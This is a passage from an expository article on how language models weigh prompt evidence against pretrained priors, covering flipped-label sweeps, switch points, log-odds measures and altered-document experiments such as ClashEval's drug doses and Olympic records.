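# Graded Conflict Between In-Context Evidence and Pretrained Priors in Language Models

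## What it means for a prompt to contradict what a model learned in training

A language model learns from a very large body of text and then continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Most of the time, the prompt is consistent with what the model learned in training. If a user asks for the capital of Poland, for example, nothing in the prompt conflicts with the learned answer, Warsaw. But a prompt can also contain examples with wrong answers or a document with a false date. In that case, the prompt supports a different answer from the one the model learned. Researchers create such conflicts on purpose, strengthen them in steps, and record the step at which the model's answers switch from following its training to following the prompt.

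In a small sorting task, for example, the prompt lists a few film reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with an unlabeled review for the model to label. Each pair of review and label is called an in-context example, or demonstration. The three versions of the prompt below differ only in their labels.

| Text in the prompt | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
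| "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours of my life, gone." | negative | positive | foo |
| "I went back the next night to see it again." | positive | negative | bar |
| "The plot makes no sense and the jokes are worse." | negative | positive | foo |
| "Dull from the first scene to the last." | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer that the examples support* | negative | positive | foo |
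| *Answer that training supports* | negative | negative | none |

The design comes from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. When the labels are correct, the model can reach the right answer, "negative", in two ways. It may have worked out the rule from the four examples, or it may have picked up little more than the format from them and applied what it learned about film reviews in training. Both lead to the same answer, so this version cannot show which one happened.

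Flipping labels means systematically swapping each one for its opposite. If the labels in a prompt's examples are flipped, a model that follows the examples will label a review calling a film dull "positive", while a model that relies on its training will label it "negative". Random labels, by contrast, carry no information about the reviews. In a task with two labels, flipping a randomly chosen half of them has the same effect as assigning labels at random, so the examples begin to support the opposite rule only when more than half of the labels are flipped.

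With unrelated labels, training supplies no competing answer. Ordinary writing doesn't link a dull film to "foo", so the model can learn that link only from the examples. It still needs everything it has learned about boredom, sarcasm and how people write reviews; the swap removes only the ready-made link from that knowledge to a label word. This makes the third version useful to compare with the second. If a model answers "foo" correctly but still answers "negative" when the labels are flipped, it can evidently learn a rule from examples but has trouble overriding the rule it already had.

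### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Training software feeds the model real text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the output. What the model has learned about Warsaw appears as a tendency to give that word a high probability after certain questions, such as one about Poland's capital. The weights contain no entry for Poland that an engineer could look up.

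In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The four labelled reviews change the answer to the fifth because the model computes that answer from the whole prompt, and the effect ends when the prompt is removed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "in-weights" learning, which does change the weights. Like other work, it treats in-context learning as something like Bayesian inference, with training supplying the starting odds and the examples supplying evidence. Much of the literature describes the same contrast as one between parametric knowledge, named after the weights or "parameters", and contextual knowledge.

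A model's prior is the answer it gives from training alone. Experimenters measure it by asking the question without the conflicting material. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) write *r(q)* for the response to a question *q* on its own and *r(q|c)* for the response when a context *c* precedes the question. A conflict exists when *c* supports an answer other than *r(q)*. They also measure the prior's strength by averaging the log probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its unaided answer. Two models may both answer Warsaw, one with near certainty and the other with a probability of 0.6, and it would be odd to expect both to resist a conflicting context equally.

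A model's prior can be wrong. *ClashEval* gives the example of the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The reference value was 30 mg, but the model answered 20 mg when it had no document to consult. A document giving the correct 30 mg therefore contradicts that model's prior, as would one giving 45 mg. Whether a model should follow the prompt is thus a different question from whether it does, and a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false ones.

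Experimenters who don't measure the prior can easily misread their results. Take a prompt that Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, borrow from earlier work: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". If the model answers London, the prompt may have overridden the prior, or the model may never have learned the capital of Poland. To distinguish these cases, Fouilhé and colleagues also ask each model to complete the bare fact without the false statement before it. They warn against using only one phrasing, because rewording the question can change how much the model relies on memory or the prompt, even when the false statement stays the same. The question used to establish the prior should therefore match the question used under conflict, word for word where possible.

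The training data also contradicts itself on some facts, such as who holds an office or when an event happened. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict and distinguishes it from context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts stored knowledge. A graded test measures only context-memory conflict, but intra-memory conflict interferes with it because a model with conflicting stored answers has no single prior for the prompt to contradict. An experimenter who wants a clean conflict will therefore prefer facts on which the model answers consistently without evidence in the prompt.

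### From one conflict to a graded series

The simplest experiment uses one level of conflict, usually the maximum. Either every label in the prompt is wrong, or one document states one false fact. The experimenter measures the context-following rate, which is the share of test items on which the model gives the answer supported by the context but not by the prior.

In an invented example, Model A starts to follow flipped labels after three examples and Model B after twenty. Both follow the prompt in a test with thirty-two flipped examples, and neither does in a test with one. In a test with ten, A follows the prompt and B does not, so an experimenter might conclude that B ignores its prompt, although B would follow it with ten more examples. Each of the three counts is a valid choice, but it gives only one point on a curve, and an experimenter who has only that point cannot tell where on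 the curve it lies.

Looking only at final answers hides a second thing, which is movement that stops short of a switch. The log-odds make it visible. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, here

log-odds = ln( *P*(context's answer) / *P*(prior's answer) ),

so they are negative while the prior is ahead, zero when the two answers are equally likely, and positive once the context leads. Say that after one flipped example a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.001 and "negative" 0.999. The log-odds are about −6.9. After four examples the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, and the log-odds have climbed to about −0.4. The model prints "negative" both times. Anyone reading only the printed labels would report that three further examples had no effect, although they did nearly all the work of changing the answer.

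A graded series varies the conflict in steps and takes this reading at each one. For example, Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, keeps eight demonstrations in the prompt and changes how many are labeled "cat" and how many "dog", then asks about an animal whose description fits a dog. The answers form a curve when plotted against the number of "cat" labels. A steady decline suggests something different from a curve that stays flat until the last label and then drops.

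The most useful single number on such a curve is the switch point, the level of conflict at which the context's answer and the prior's answer are equally likely. Bigelow and colleagues call it a transition point, and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) calls it an inflection point, reached at a certain length of context. The switch point is measured in whatever the experimenter varied, such as examples, documents, or a percentage of labels. It may not exist within the range tested, because some models do not switch at any level of conflict that fits in the prompt.

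Switch points let us compare models on a common scale, but Model B's late switch has at least two possible causes. Its prior may have been stronger, so that its log-odds started further below zero, or each example may have moved it less. We can't distinguish these causes from a single test point, but we often can from a curve that starts at a measured prior, because a stronger prior lowers the curve's starting point, while a smaller effect per example makes the curve rise more slowly.

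### More contrary evidence, or a more extreme claim

"More conflict" can mean either more contrary evidence or a larger contradiction. The amount of contrary evidence is the number or share of examples or documents that contradict the prior. The size of the contradiction is how far the value in the prompt lies from the value the model would give without that evidence.

Experiments that flip labels can vary only the amount of conflicting evidence. A review is either positive or negative, so every flipped label is equally wrong, and the experimenter can increase the conflict only by flipping more of them. Experiments with facts can vary either the amount of evidence or the size of the contradiction. Wu and colleagues vary the size. They take a document containing a correct number and multiply that number by factors from 0.1 to 10, and they change names slightly or comically, so that Bob Green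 becomes Rob Greene in one version and Blob Lawnface in another. In one of their experiments, Fouilhé and colleagues instead vary the amount by pasting the same false sentence about a capital into the prompt one, two, four or eight times.

More contrary evidence usually pushes a model towards the context, while a more extreme value tends to push it back towards its prior. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) lists resistance to obviously false facts among the known influences on which source a model follows. A human reader would behave in much the same way, because eight examples that all break the usual rule in the same manner probably mean that someone intends a different rule, whereas a single leaflet recommending ten times the normal dose probably contains a misprint. The direction of the curves does not show whether anything like this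 reasoning goes on inside a language model.

Two studies can disagree about whether stronger conflict makes a model more likely to follow its prompt and both be correct, because they use "stronger conflict" to mean different things. Suppose one team strengthens the conflict by adding more flipped examples to the prompt and finds that the model becomes more likely to follow it. Another team adds zeros to a dose stated in the prompt and finds that the model becomes no more likely to follow it. Many apparent disagreements about how readily language models follow prompts that contradict their training come from this difference in definition.

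Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by an independent researcher, traces several others to differences in the test situation, such as whether the model has already committed to an answer before the false document appears. *Task Matters* (2025) points to how much knowledge the task demands. These explanations can hold alongside the confusion of amount with size, and a careful experiment has to vary one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed.

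Adding documents to a prompt does not automatically add contrary evidence. Wu and colleagues supplied four extra documents per question, but chose them for their similarity to the question, which does not guarantee that they repeat the false value. Such documents lengthen the prompt and may even dilute the conflict. Experiments that vary only the number of contradicting documents, or only how far their value is from the model's prior, also cannot predict what happens when both change at once. For example, if a model's prior for a dose is 20 mg and five documents all give 200 mg, the number of documents should make the model more likely to follow the context, while the absurdity of the figure should make it less likely to.

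### From switch points to instructions and habits

A graded test most directly establishes where a model switches from following its training to following the prompt. Establishing how that point moves with a model's size and training requires comparing many models. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that large models could follow flipped labels, while small ones mostly kept to their training. However, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) still reports severe difficulty on one flipped yes/no task for a model that had only its prompt to learn from. The kind of training matters too, above all instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on tasks phrased as instructions.

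A switch point shows much less clearly whether a model puts habit before instruction. A habit here is behaviour that training made usual and that persists when the prompt asks for something else, but it can be hard to tell what the prompt asks for. Someone who gives the model four flipped reviews has only hinted that the dull film should be labelled "positive", and a model that answers "negative" may be using the word in its ordinary sense. Jeripity Venkata makes the request explicit by presenting the same false sentence once with an order to answer only from the document and once with an order to use the model's own knowledge. Following the sentence obeys the first order but disobeys the second. Without an explicit request, a late switch point is evidence of a strong prior, but it takes a further argument to show that the model puts habit before instruction.

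## Varying the share and number of wrongly labelled examples

The simplest way to increase the conflict in steps is to mislabel a growing share of the examples in a prompt. This is simple because labels are short, the experimenter knows the correct ones, and changing them leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The experimenter can also mislabel every example and add more of them. Most early experiments varied the share and used at most sixteen examples, and much of the later debate has been about whether sixteen was enough.

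### Building the sweep

The procedure starts with a task that the model already does well when the labels are correct. A model that can't do the task has no prior for wrong labels to contradict, and its accuracy is already too low to fall much. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo et al., 2022) includes a task in which the model decides whether two medical questions mean the same thing. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, got 50.9% right when the examples carried correct labels and 44.9% when every label was wrong. Guessing would get about 50%, so this small drop is little evidence of whether GPT-J uses labels.

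Next, the experimenter fixes the number of examples, their order and the balance between the classes. For example, the prompt might hold sixteen film reviews, eight positive and eight negative, in a fixed shuffled order. At the first level, all sixteen labels are correct. At the second, the experimenter flips four labels, two on positive reviews and two on negative ones, so each label word still appears eight times. The later levels have eight, twelve and sixteen flips. Each level keeps the earlier flips and adds new ones, so neighbouring prompts differ only in four labels.

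Label balance matters because a model can do quite well by repeating the most common label in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues drew their examples at random from each dataset, some of which are lopsided. On a two-label hate-speech task about race, GPT-J scored 78.16% with correct labels. It scored exactly the same, with no variation over five draws, after the experimenters shuffled the labels among the examples. With every label wrong, it scored 22.07%. A program that always printed the prompt's most common label would produce almost the same three scores, because flipping every label in a lopsided prompt turns the rare label into the common one. The 56-point fall therefore doesn't show that GPT-J adopted the reversed rule.

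The order of examples matters because later ones influence predictions more. Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, compared prompts that put correctly labelled examples first, put flipped ones first, or alternated the two. Even after equal numbers of both kinds, the models' predictions differed between the prompts and favoured whichever labelling came last. An experimenter who puts all the flipped examples at the end of the prompt will therefore overstate the effect of a given share. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling the examples made less difference in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping examples with the same label still hurt performance.

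Only the labels in the prompt change. The answer key keeps the ordinary label for the review at the end, so accuracy means the same thing at every level and a fall shows the model moving away from its training. Some experimenters also flip the answer key, so a high score means the model is following the prompt. The choice hardly matters with two labels, since the two scores add up to 100% as long as the model prints one of the labels. It does matter with three, as in a task from *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 paper discussed below. The task uses the labels "hate", "neutral" and "non-hate", and replaces "hate" with "non-hate" in the examples. A model that answers "neutral" to a hateful post is then following neither its training nor the prompt, and an experimenter needs both scores to notice.

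The last step is to repeat everything with fresh draws of examples. Yoo and colleagues found that with three quarters of the labels correct, GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews was 75.8%, with a spread of ±15.7 points over five draws. Five draws with that much variation can't reliably separate a true 70% from a true 80%. Kossen and colleagues averaged over 100 draws for flipped labels and 500 for random ones. This was feasible because each run of the model gave them a prediction after every number of examples. A language model predicts each token in its prompt, including the examples' labels, from the text before it, so its prediction for the ninth label is its answer after eight examples. This method scores the predictions against the labels in the prompt, including flipped ones.

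### Why random and flipped labels are different treatments

A model that stays accurate when the examples have random labels has shown only that it can do the task without the examples' help, because random labels don't consistently support a different answer. This result doesn't show whether the model would abandon its prior if flipped labels consistently contradicted it.

The relation between the two treatments depends on the number of classes, *C*. Let *s* be the share of examples with the correct label. If the classes are equally common and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other *C* − 1 classes, then a share *s* of the examples in each class has the right label and a share (1 − *s*)/(*C* − 1) has each wrong one. The right label stops being more common than each wrong one when these two shares are equal, at *s* = 1/*C*.

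With two classes this gives the halfway point described earlier, and with six classes the point is one sixth. After half the labels in a six-class task are flipped, 50% of the examples in each class still have the right label, and each of the five wrong labels appears on only 10%. A model that learned from such a prompt would therefore learn the ordinary rule. The table gives the average information, in bits, that one label carries about the class of its text. One bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question.

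| Share of labels that are correct | Two classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

In the two-class column, a prompt whose labels are all wrong is as informative as one whose labels are all correct, because ruling out one label leaves only the other. In the six-class column, a wrong label rules out only one class of six. Such examples weaken the ordinary rule without establishing another, so an experimenter who wants a real conflict has to exchange the labels consistently, for instance by labelling every question about a location "number" and every question about a number "location". Consistently exchanging the labels of all six classes restores the full 2.58 bits.

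The accuracies that Yoo and colleagues report for GPT-J fit this arithmetic. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six classes by the type of answer they call for, GPT-J scored 17.9% with no correct labels, 28.1% with random labels and 30.2% with a quarter of the labels correct. Random labels should fall between the other two, since about one sixth of them are correct. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, accuracy was 53.6% with random labels and 59.4% with half the labels correct, a difference well within the spread between draws. The results for the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, fit less well. Its SST-2 accuracy was 84.9% with random labels and 70.8% with half the labels correct, though both figures varied by more than ten points from draw to draw.

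Even in a two-class task, the treatments match only on average. If a coin toss decides each of sixteen labels, about one prompt in ten has eleven or more correct labels, and another one in ten has five or fewer. Flipping exactly eight labels removes this variation.

### The experiments with sixteen examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the debate with an experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They compared prompts with correctly labelled examples, randomly labelled examples and no examples, using six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets. Prompts with examples contained sixteen, usually with five random draws. They applied each model in two ways. The "direct" method computes the probability of each label given the text. The "channel" method computes the probability of the text given each label and picks the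 label that makes the text most probable.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. The team then lowered the share of correct labels step by step on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of its gain from having examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice, but its classification score dropped by nearly ten points. When the number of examples varied, the gap between correct and random labels mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, and scores rose little beyond eight examples.

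Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model what the labels are, what kind of text to expect and how the answers are laid out. Other changes to the prompt supported this. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of most of the models they tried by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the label words with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16.

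Two features of the design made labels look less important than they are. The headline figures are averages over many datasets, and the team notes that the direct versions of GPT-2, GPT-J and one other model did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. When a model is already guessing, changing the labels barely lowers its performance, so these datasets pull the average drop toward zero.

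Yoo and colleagues replied by measuring each dataset separately. They used seventeen classification datasets, sixteen examples and five draws, and fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels rose from 0 to 100%:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*s*,

where *y* is the accuracy and *s* the percentage of correct labels. They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Averaged over the datasets it came to 0.309, so that each percentage point of wrong labels cost about 0.31 points of accuracy, or about 31 points from one end of the sweep to the other. The slopes of single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

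The next table shows five of the seventeen rows for GPT-J. The last column gives the slope of a least-squares fit to the five accuracies in each row.

| Dataset (classes) | 0% correct | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 49.4 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 75.8 | 90.3 | 0.38 |
| TREC, questions (6) | 17.9 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 0.32 |
| Financial PhraseBank, news (3) | 18.3 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 0.55 |
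| RTE, whether one text implies another (2) | 44.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 0.10 |
| WNLI, what a pronoun refers to (2) | 48.5 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 46.8 | −0.02 |

RTE and WNLI have the flattest lines, and even with perfect labels GPT-J scores barely above chance on RTE and below chance on WNLI. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets, where the model already performed poorly on tasks with sensitivity below 0.1. Difficulty does not explain all of the remaining variation, though. When Wei and colleagues tested models of different sizes, accuracy on the SUBJ dataset fell as more labels were flipped, even in small models, and they could not explain why that task was so easy to reverse.

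The slope also depends on the prompt setup. It was smaller with the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their headline results, and with longer task descriptions, such as one asking whether the following review is positive or negative. Part of the slope came from imbalanced datasets. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the examples in those datasets, the average slope fell but remained positive, at 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. So the models were using the pairing of text and label, not just how often each label appeared.

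A second measure from the same work compares random labels with having no examples:

GLER = (*y*ᴳᵀ − *y*ᴿᴸ) / (*y*ᴳᵀ − *y*⁰),

where *y*ᴳᵀ is the accuracy with correct ("ground-truth") labels, *y*ᴿᴸ the accuracy with random labels and *y*⁰ the accuracy without examples. The result is the share of the examples' benefit that depends on their labels being right. For GPT-J on TREC it is (49.2 − 28.1) / (49.2 − 21.6), or about 0.77. Yoo and colleagues cut the ratio off at 1, and on SST-2 this hides something. GPT-J got 75.5% of the film reviews right with no examples and only 53.6% with randomly labelled ones, so the bad examples did worse than wipe out the benefit of good ones.

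The 49.4% in the first row may be the most informative number in the table. It shows that GPT-J's accuracy fell to the level of guessing when every label was wrong. If the model had followed the flipped labels as faithfully as the correct ones, its accuracy would have been about 10%. It scored 33.7% on a second measure, which averages over the two labels and is near one third when a model gives the same answer to everything. Sixteen flipped reviews stopped GPT-J from using what it had learned about film reviews, but it didn't learn the opposite rule from them. A straight line fitted to the accuracies has a steep slope, but it doesn't show this difference between guessing and learning the opposite rule.

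### From sixteen examples to as many as fit

If sixteen flipped examples only disrupt a model's predictions, more might make it follow the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, using LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's predictions as the number of examples rose from zero to the most its input could hold.

The first experiments used random labels to test the claim of Min and colleagues. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse, as measured by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the largest number of examples, random labels lowered LLaMa-2-70B's log-likelihood by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. Accuracy often fell much less, and the harm grew with the number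 of examples, which helps explain why an experiment that measured accuracy with sixteen examples found so little effect.

To check that models can learn from labels at all, the team asked them to name the sender of private messages between two of its members, which no model could have seen in training. All the models soon beat guessing, and the larger LLaMa-2 models did better than the smaller ones.

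Kossen and colleagues then flipped the labels. Accuracy, scored against the flipped labels, rose significantly above guessing, so in most cases these models did pass the switch point. But their predictions never became as certain with flipped labels as with correct ones. The team measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. With as many examples as the input could hold, the entropy of LLaMa-2-70B was higher under flipped labels than under correct ones by 0.17 on film reviews, 0.40 on financial news and 1.00 on news topics. The curves had flattened out by then, and the team inferred that further examples would be unlikely to close the gap. The same models learned labels with no prior meaning, "A" and "B", more slowly than correct labels but faster than flipped ones, as expected if the prior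 works against the flipped examples.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They put hundreds of examples with flipped labels in a single prompt and reported that this many can overcome a preference from pretraining.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions do. Kossen and colleagues also found that flipped examples change most answers. Their claim that the prior survives rests mainly on the models' certainty, and a model can reach high accuracy on flipped labels while remaining less sure of them. Their forecast is still in dispute. They expected the curve to stay flat beyond the number of examples their models could fit in context, and Agarwal and colleagues used more examples than that.

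Agarwal and colleagues also used a different model, so the larger number of examples may not fully explain their result. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, by Bornschein and colleagues, shows how much the choice of model can matter. It repeats another of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, in which a model has to work out, at each digit of a twenty-digit string, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, got about 20% of the strings entirely right after 100 examples, while the smaller Gemma-2 27B got no more than about 2% right after 300. The models differed this much even though the task has no prior to overcome. To settle the dispute over flipped labels, researchers would need to test a single model that accepts long inputs on a task from the earlier experiments, recording both accuracy and certainty as the number of examples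 grows.

The flipped yes/no task on which Bornschein and colleagues reported severe difficulty is Navigate, a puzzle that lists a series of steps and turns and asks whether a person who follows them ends up back at the start. In the flipped version, the model has to answer "No" when the person does return and "Yes" otherwise. Gemma-2 27B's accuracy started below 50%. A model that couldn't solve the puzzle would be right half the time under either labelling, so a lower score means that Gemma was often solving the puzzle and giving the ordinary answer. With examples alone, it continued to struggle in tests with up to 150 of them.

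Training the weights on the same examples worked much better, and it worked best when each training item also had examples in its prompt. Explicitly warning that all answers were reversed further improved both kinds of trained model. Kossen and colleagues found warnings less effective for models without such training. Some warnings helped at first, but the advantage faded as the number of examples grew.

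Part of the trouble with Navigate may be that, unlike with film reviews, the model has to trace a path before it has an answer to reverse. The flipped examples also make sense only if the model solves most of them correctly, because a flipped label matches a wrong solution. If a model solves 80% of the puzzles, only 80% of the flipped labels would contradict its answers.

### Flipped labels in newer models

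Results from 2025 and 2026 extend the test to newer small models, and they also seem to disagree. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight flipped examples and five random draws. It reports that the models overrode the ordinary meaning of the labels at a rate of 0.0% in all 320 combinations. Yet accuracy fell steadily as flipped examples were added, often by more than 40 points on sentiment tasks.

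Those two findings are hard to reconcile if "override" means giving the flipped answer. In a two-label task, any answer that is wrong by the original labels is either the flipped label or not a label. An override rate of zero alongside a 40-point fall in accuracy therefore implies that many of the answers weren't labels, or that override was defined more strictly than as giving the flipped answer on a given item. GPT-J's 49.4% on film reviews raises the same difficulty, because flipped examples can ruin a model's accuracy long before it follows them consistently.

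In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all of the models learned flipped labels to some degree, and attention-based models gained most as the number of examples grew. The study included models with little more than a billion parameters, some of them state-space models. These compress the prompt into a running summary of fixed size, whereas transformers use attention to look back at every token. The results seem more optimistic, but this experiment also scores answers against the flipped labels, and it reports the gain over having no examples. A model that relies on its prior scores very low without examples, so it can improve a good deal and still give the ordinary answer most of the time.

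In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) avoid much of this confusion by reporting log-odds. They gave Qwen3 models twelve examples, six per class, of simple distinctions such as animals against food or English against Spanish. Each prompt appeared once with natural label words and once with the two words swapped. With swapped labels, the average log-odds in favour of the examples' answer were −0.03 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, +0.14 at 1.7 billion, +0.35 at 4 billion and +1.05 at 8 billion. At +0.35, the examples' answer is about 1.4 times as probable as the ordinary one. Twelve swapped examples therefore bring the three smaller models close to the switch point and the largest clearly past it.

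The paired prompts also allow a calculation that accuracy can't support. Call the part of the log-odds that follows the examples *R* and the part that follows the meaning of the label words *P*. With natural labels both parts favour the same answer, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

natural = *R* + *P*,  exchanged = *R* − *P*.

Half the sum of the two measurements gives *R*, and half their difference gives *P*. For the 4-billion model, *R* is about 2.9 and *P* about 2.5, so its log-odds of +0.35 are the small difference between two strong influences. A model influenced by neither the examples nor the meanings of the labels would also score close to zero. The split assumes that each part stays the same size when the labels are swapped, which is an approximation, but it takes only one extra prompt per item.

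The Qwen3 models and those in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* have at most 12 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how many flipped examples the largest systems of 2026 would need.

### Design choices and the errors they prevent

| Choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use a task on which the model clearly beats guessing with correct labels | Taking a flat line at guessing level for indifference to labels |
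| Flip equally many labels in each class | Taking a preference for the commonest label for a learned rule |
| Spread the flips through the prompt and keep the order fixed | Crediting the share of flips with an effect of their position |
| With three or more classes, exchange labels by a fixed scheme | Testing a conflict in which the examples support no particular answer |
| Run the same examples with unrelated labels | Blaming a strong prior when the model can't learn the rule from examples at all |
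| Record log-odds and count how often the model gives each label | Confusing a model that has switched with one that repeats a single answer |
| Keep the wording of the task description fixed | Crediting the labels with a change that the description caused |
| Check that the longest prompt fits the model's input | Counting examples that the software cut off before the model could process them |

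## Varying how strongly a document contradicts a known fact

Experimenters can grade conflict in more ways with facts than with flipped labels. With a false drug dose, for example, they can vary how far it is from the true dose, how many documents state it, and whether it appears in a fluent paragraph or in one whose other sentences still fit the true dose. The model's confidence in its own answer can also vary, from near certainty to a slight preference. Experiments since 2021 have varied all of these factors, often several at once, and for years their results seemed to contradict each other.

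### From a bare question to an altered document

The experimenter first asks the question without a document, records the model's answer and its probability, and then rewords the question to check that the answer is stable.

The model next gets the question with a correct document as a control, because a model that misreads a correct document will probably misread an altered one too. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 documents containing the right Olympic records, it answered only 52.4% of the questions correctly. If Llama-3 fails to repeat an altered record, it may be giving its own answer instead, or it may not have found the figure in the document.

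Finally, the experimenter changes the answer in the document and asks again, varying one property at a time.

| What varies | How to vary it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | Multiply the number or shift the year | The surrounding text |
| Number of documents | Add documents that give the same false answer | The false answer and the style of the documents |
| Fluency | Swap a name in an existing passage, or write a new passage around the false name | The false answer and the number of reasons the text offers for it |
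| The model's confidence | Sort questions by the probability of the unaided answer | The kind of question and the size of the change |

Experimenters can set the variable in every row except the last, the model's confidence, which they can only use to sort questions. Confident answers tend to concern better-known subjects, so a difference between confident and hesitant answers may have causes other than confidence.

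### Doses, dates and comical names

ClashEval (Wu et al., 2024) mainly varies how far the document's answer is from the correct one. It tests six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, on questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. The team counts 1,294 questions, though the totals for the six domains add up to 1,278. For most numerical answers, the team multiplied the correct value by ten factors: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. Names and places have no such scale, so the team used three grades of change. Miami became Fort Lauderdale in the slight version, an invented "Marisole" in the significant one and "Miameme" in the comical one.

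The olanzapine question, with its reference answer of 30 mg and GPT-4o's unaided answer of 20 mg, shows what one item's results look like.

| Change to the correct dose | Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 3 | 20 |
| × 0.4 | 12 | 20 |
| None | 30 | 30 |
| × 1.5 | 45 | 45 |
| × 10 | 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o adopted 45 mg and rejected 300 mg, so it stopped following the document somewhere between those doses. It also rejected the two low doses, including 12 mg, which is closer than 45 mg to the model's own answer of 20 mg, both as a difference and as a ratio. Distance from the model's own answer therefore can't explain the results for this question. Distance from the reference value fits better, which is odd because the model gave a different value when it answered on its own. Other details in the document may have made 12 mg look wrong, but one question isn't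 enough to tell.

Wu and colleagues multiplied the reference value, so their scale measures how far the document is from the truth. The size of the conflict, however, depends on how far the document is from the model's own answer. GPT-4o's unaided answer was correct on only 46.7% of the questions, and on the rest the two distances differ. An experimenter who wants to measure the size of the contradiction should apply the factors to the model's own answer, or analyse only questions that the model answers correctly unaided.

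Errors in the reference values can distort the scale too. One question gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45 seconds. This would require an average speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour, so the figure presumably omits the minutes. GPT-4o rejected a tenth of that time but adopted the version multiplied by ten. That version is just over eight minutes, which is the most realistic of the values shown even though the scale treats it as extreme.

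Over the whole dataset, models followed the document less often as the altered value moved further from the original. Claude Opus adopted wrong values about 30% less often than GPT-4o at the same degree of change. On questions where the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o took the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7%. Claude Opus took the document's answer 31.3% of the time and kept its own 58.5%. The remaining answers matched neither. In one such case, GPT-4o's own answer had been 1975, the document gave 1987, and GPT-4o then answered 1977.

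When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time. Comparing this with 60.8% may overstate how well the model tells true documents from false ones, because the 90.3% comes from questions the model had got wrong on its own, and it was probably less sure of those.

Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, but the 60.8% figure is the one that measures how often a false document displaced a correct answer. It covers only questions on which the model was right and the document wrong. The 30.4% appears to be the average of that rate and the rate for questions on which only the document was right, which is zero because following the document can't be an error there. Wu and colleagues don't state this, but every model's context bias is half its rate in the other table, allowing for rounding. The same averaging reproduces the accuracy they report for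 GPT-4o, since (32.7 + 90.3) / 2 = 61.5.

### The model's confidence and the wording of the prompt

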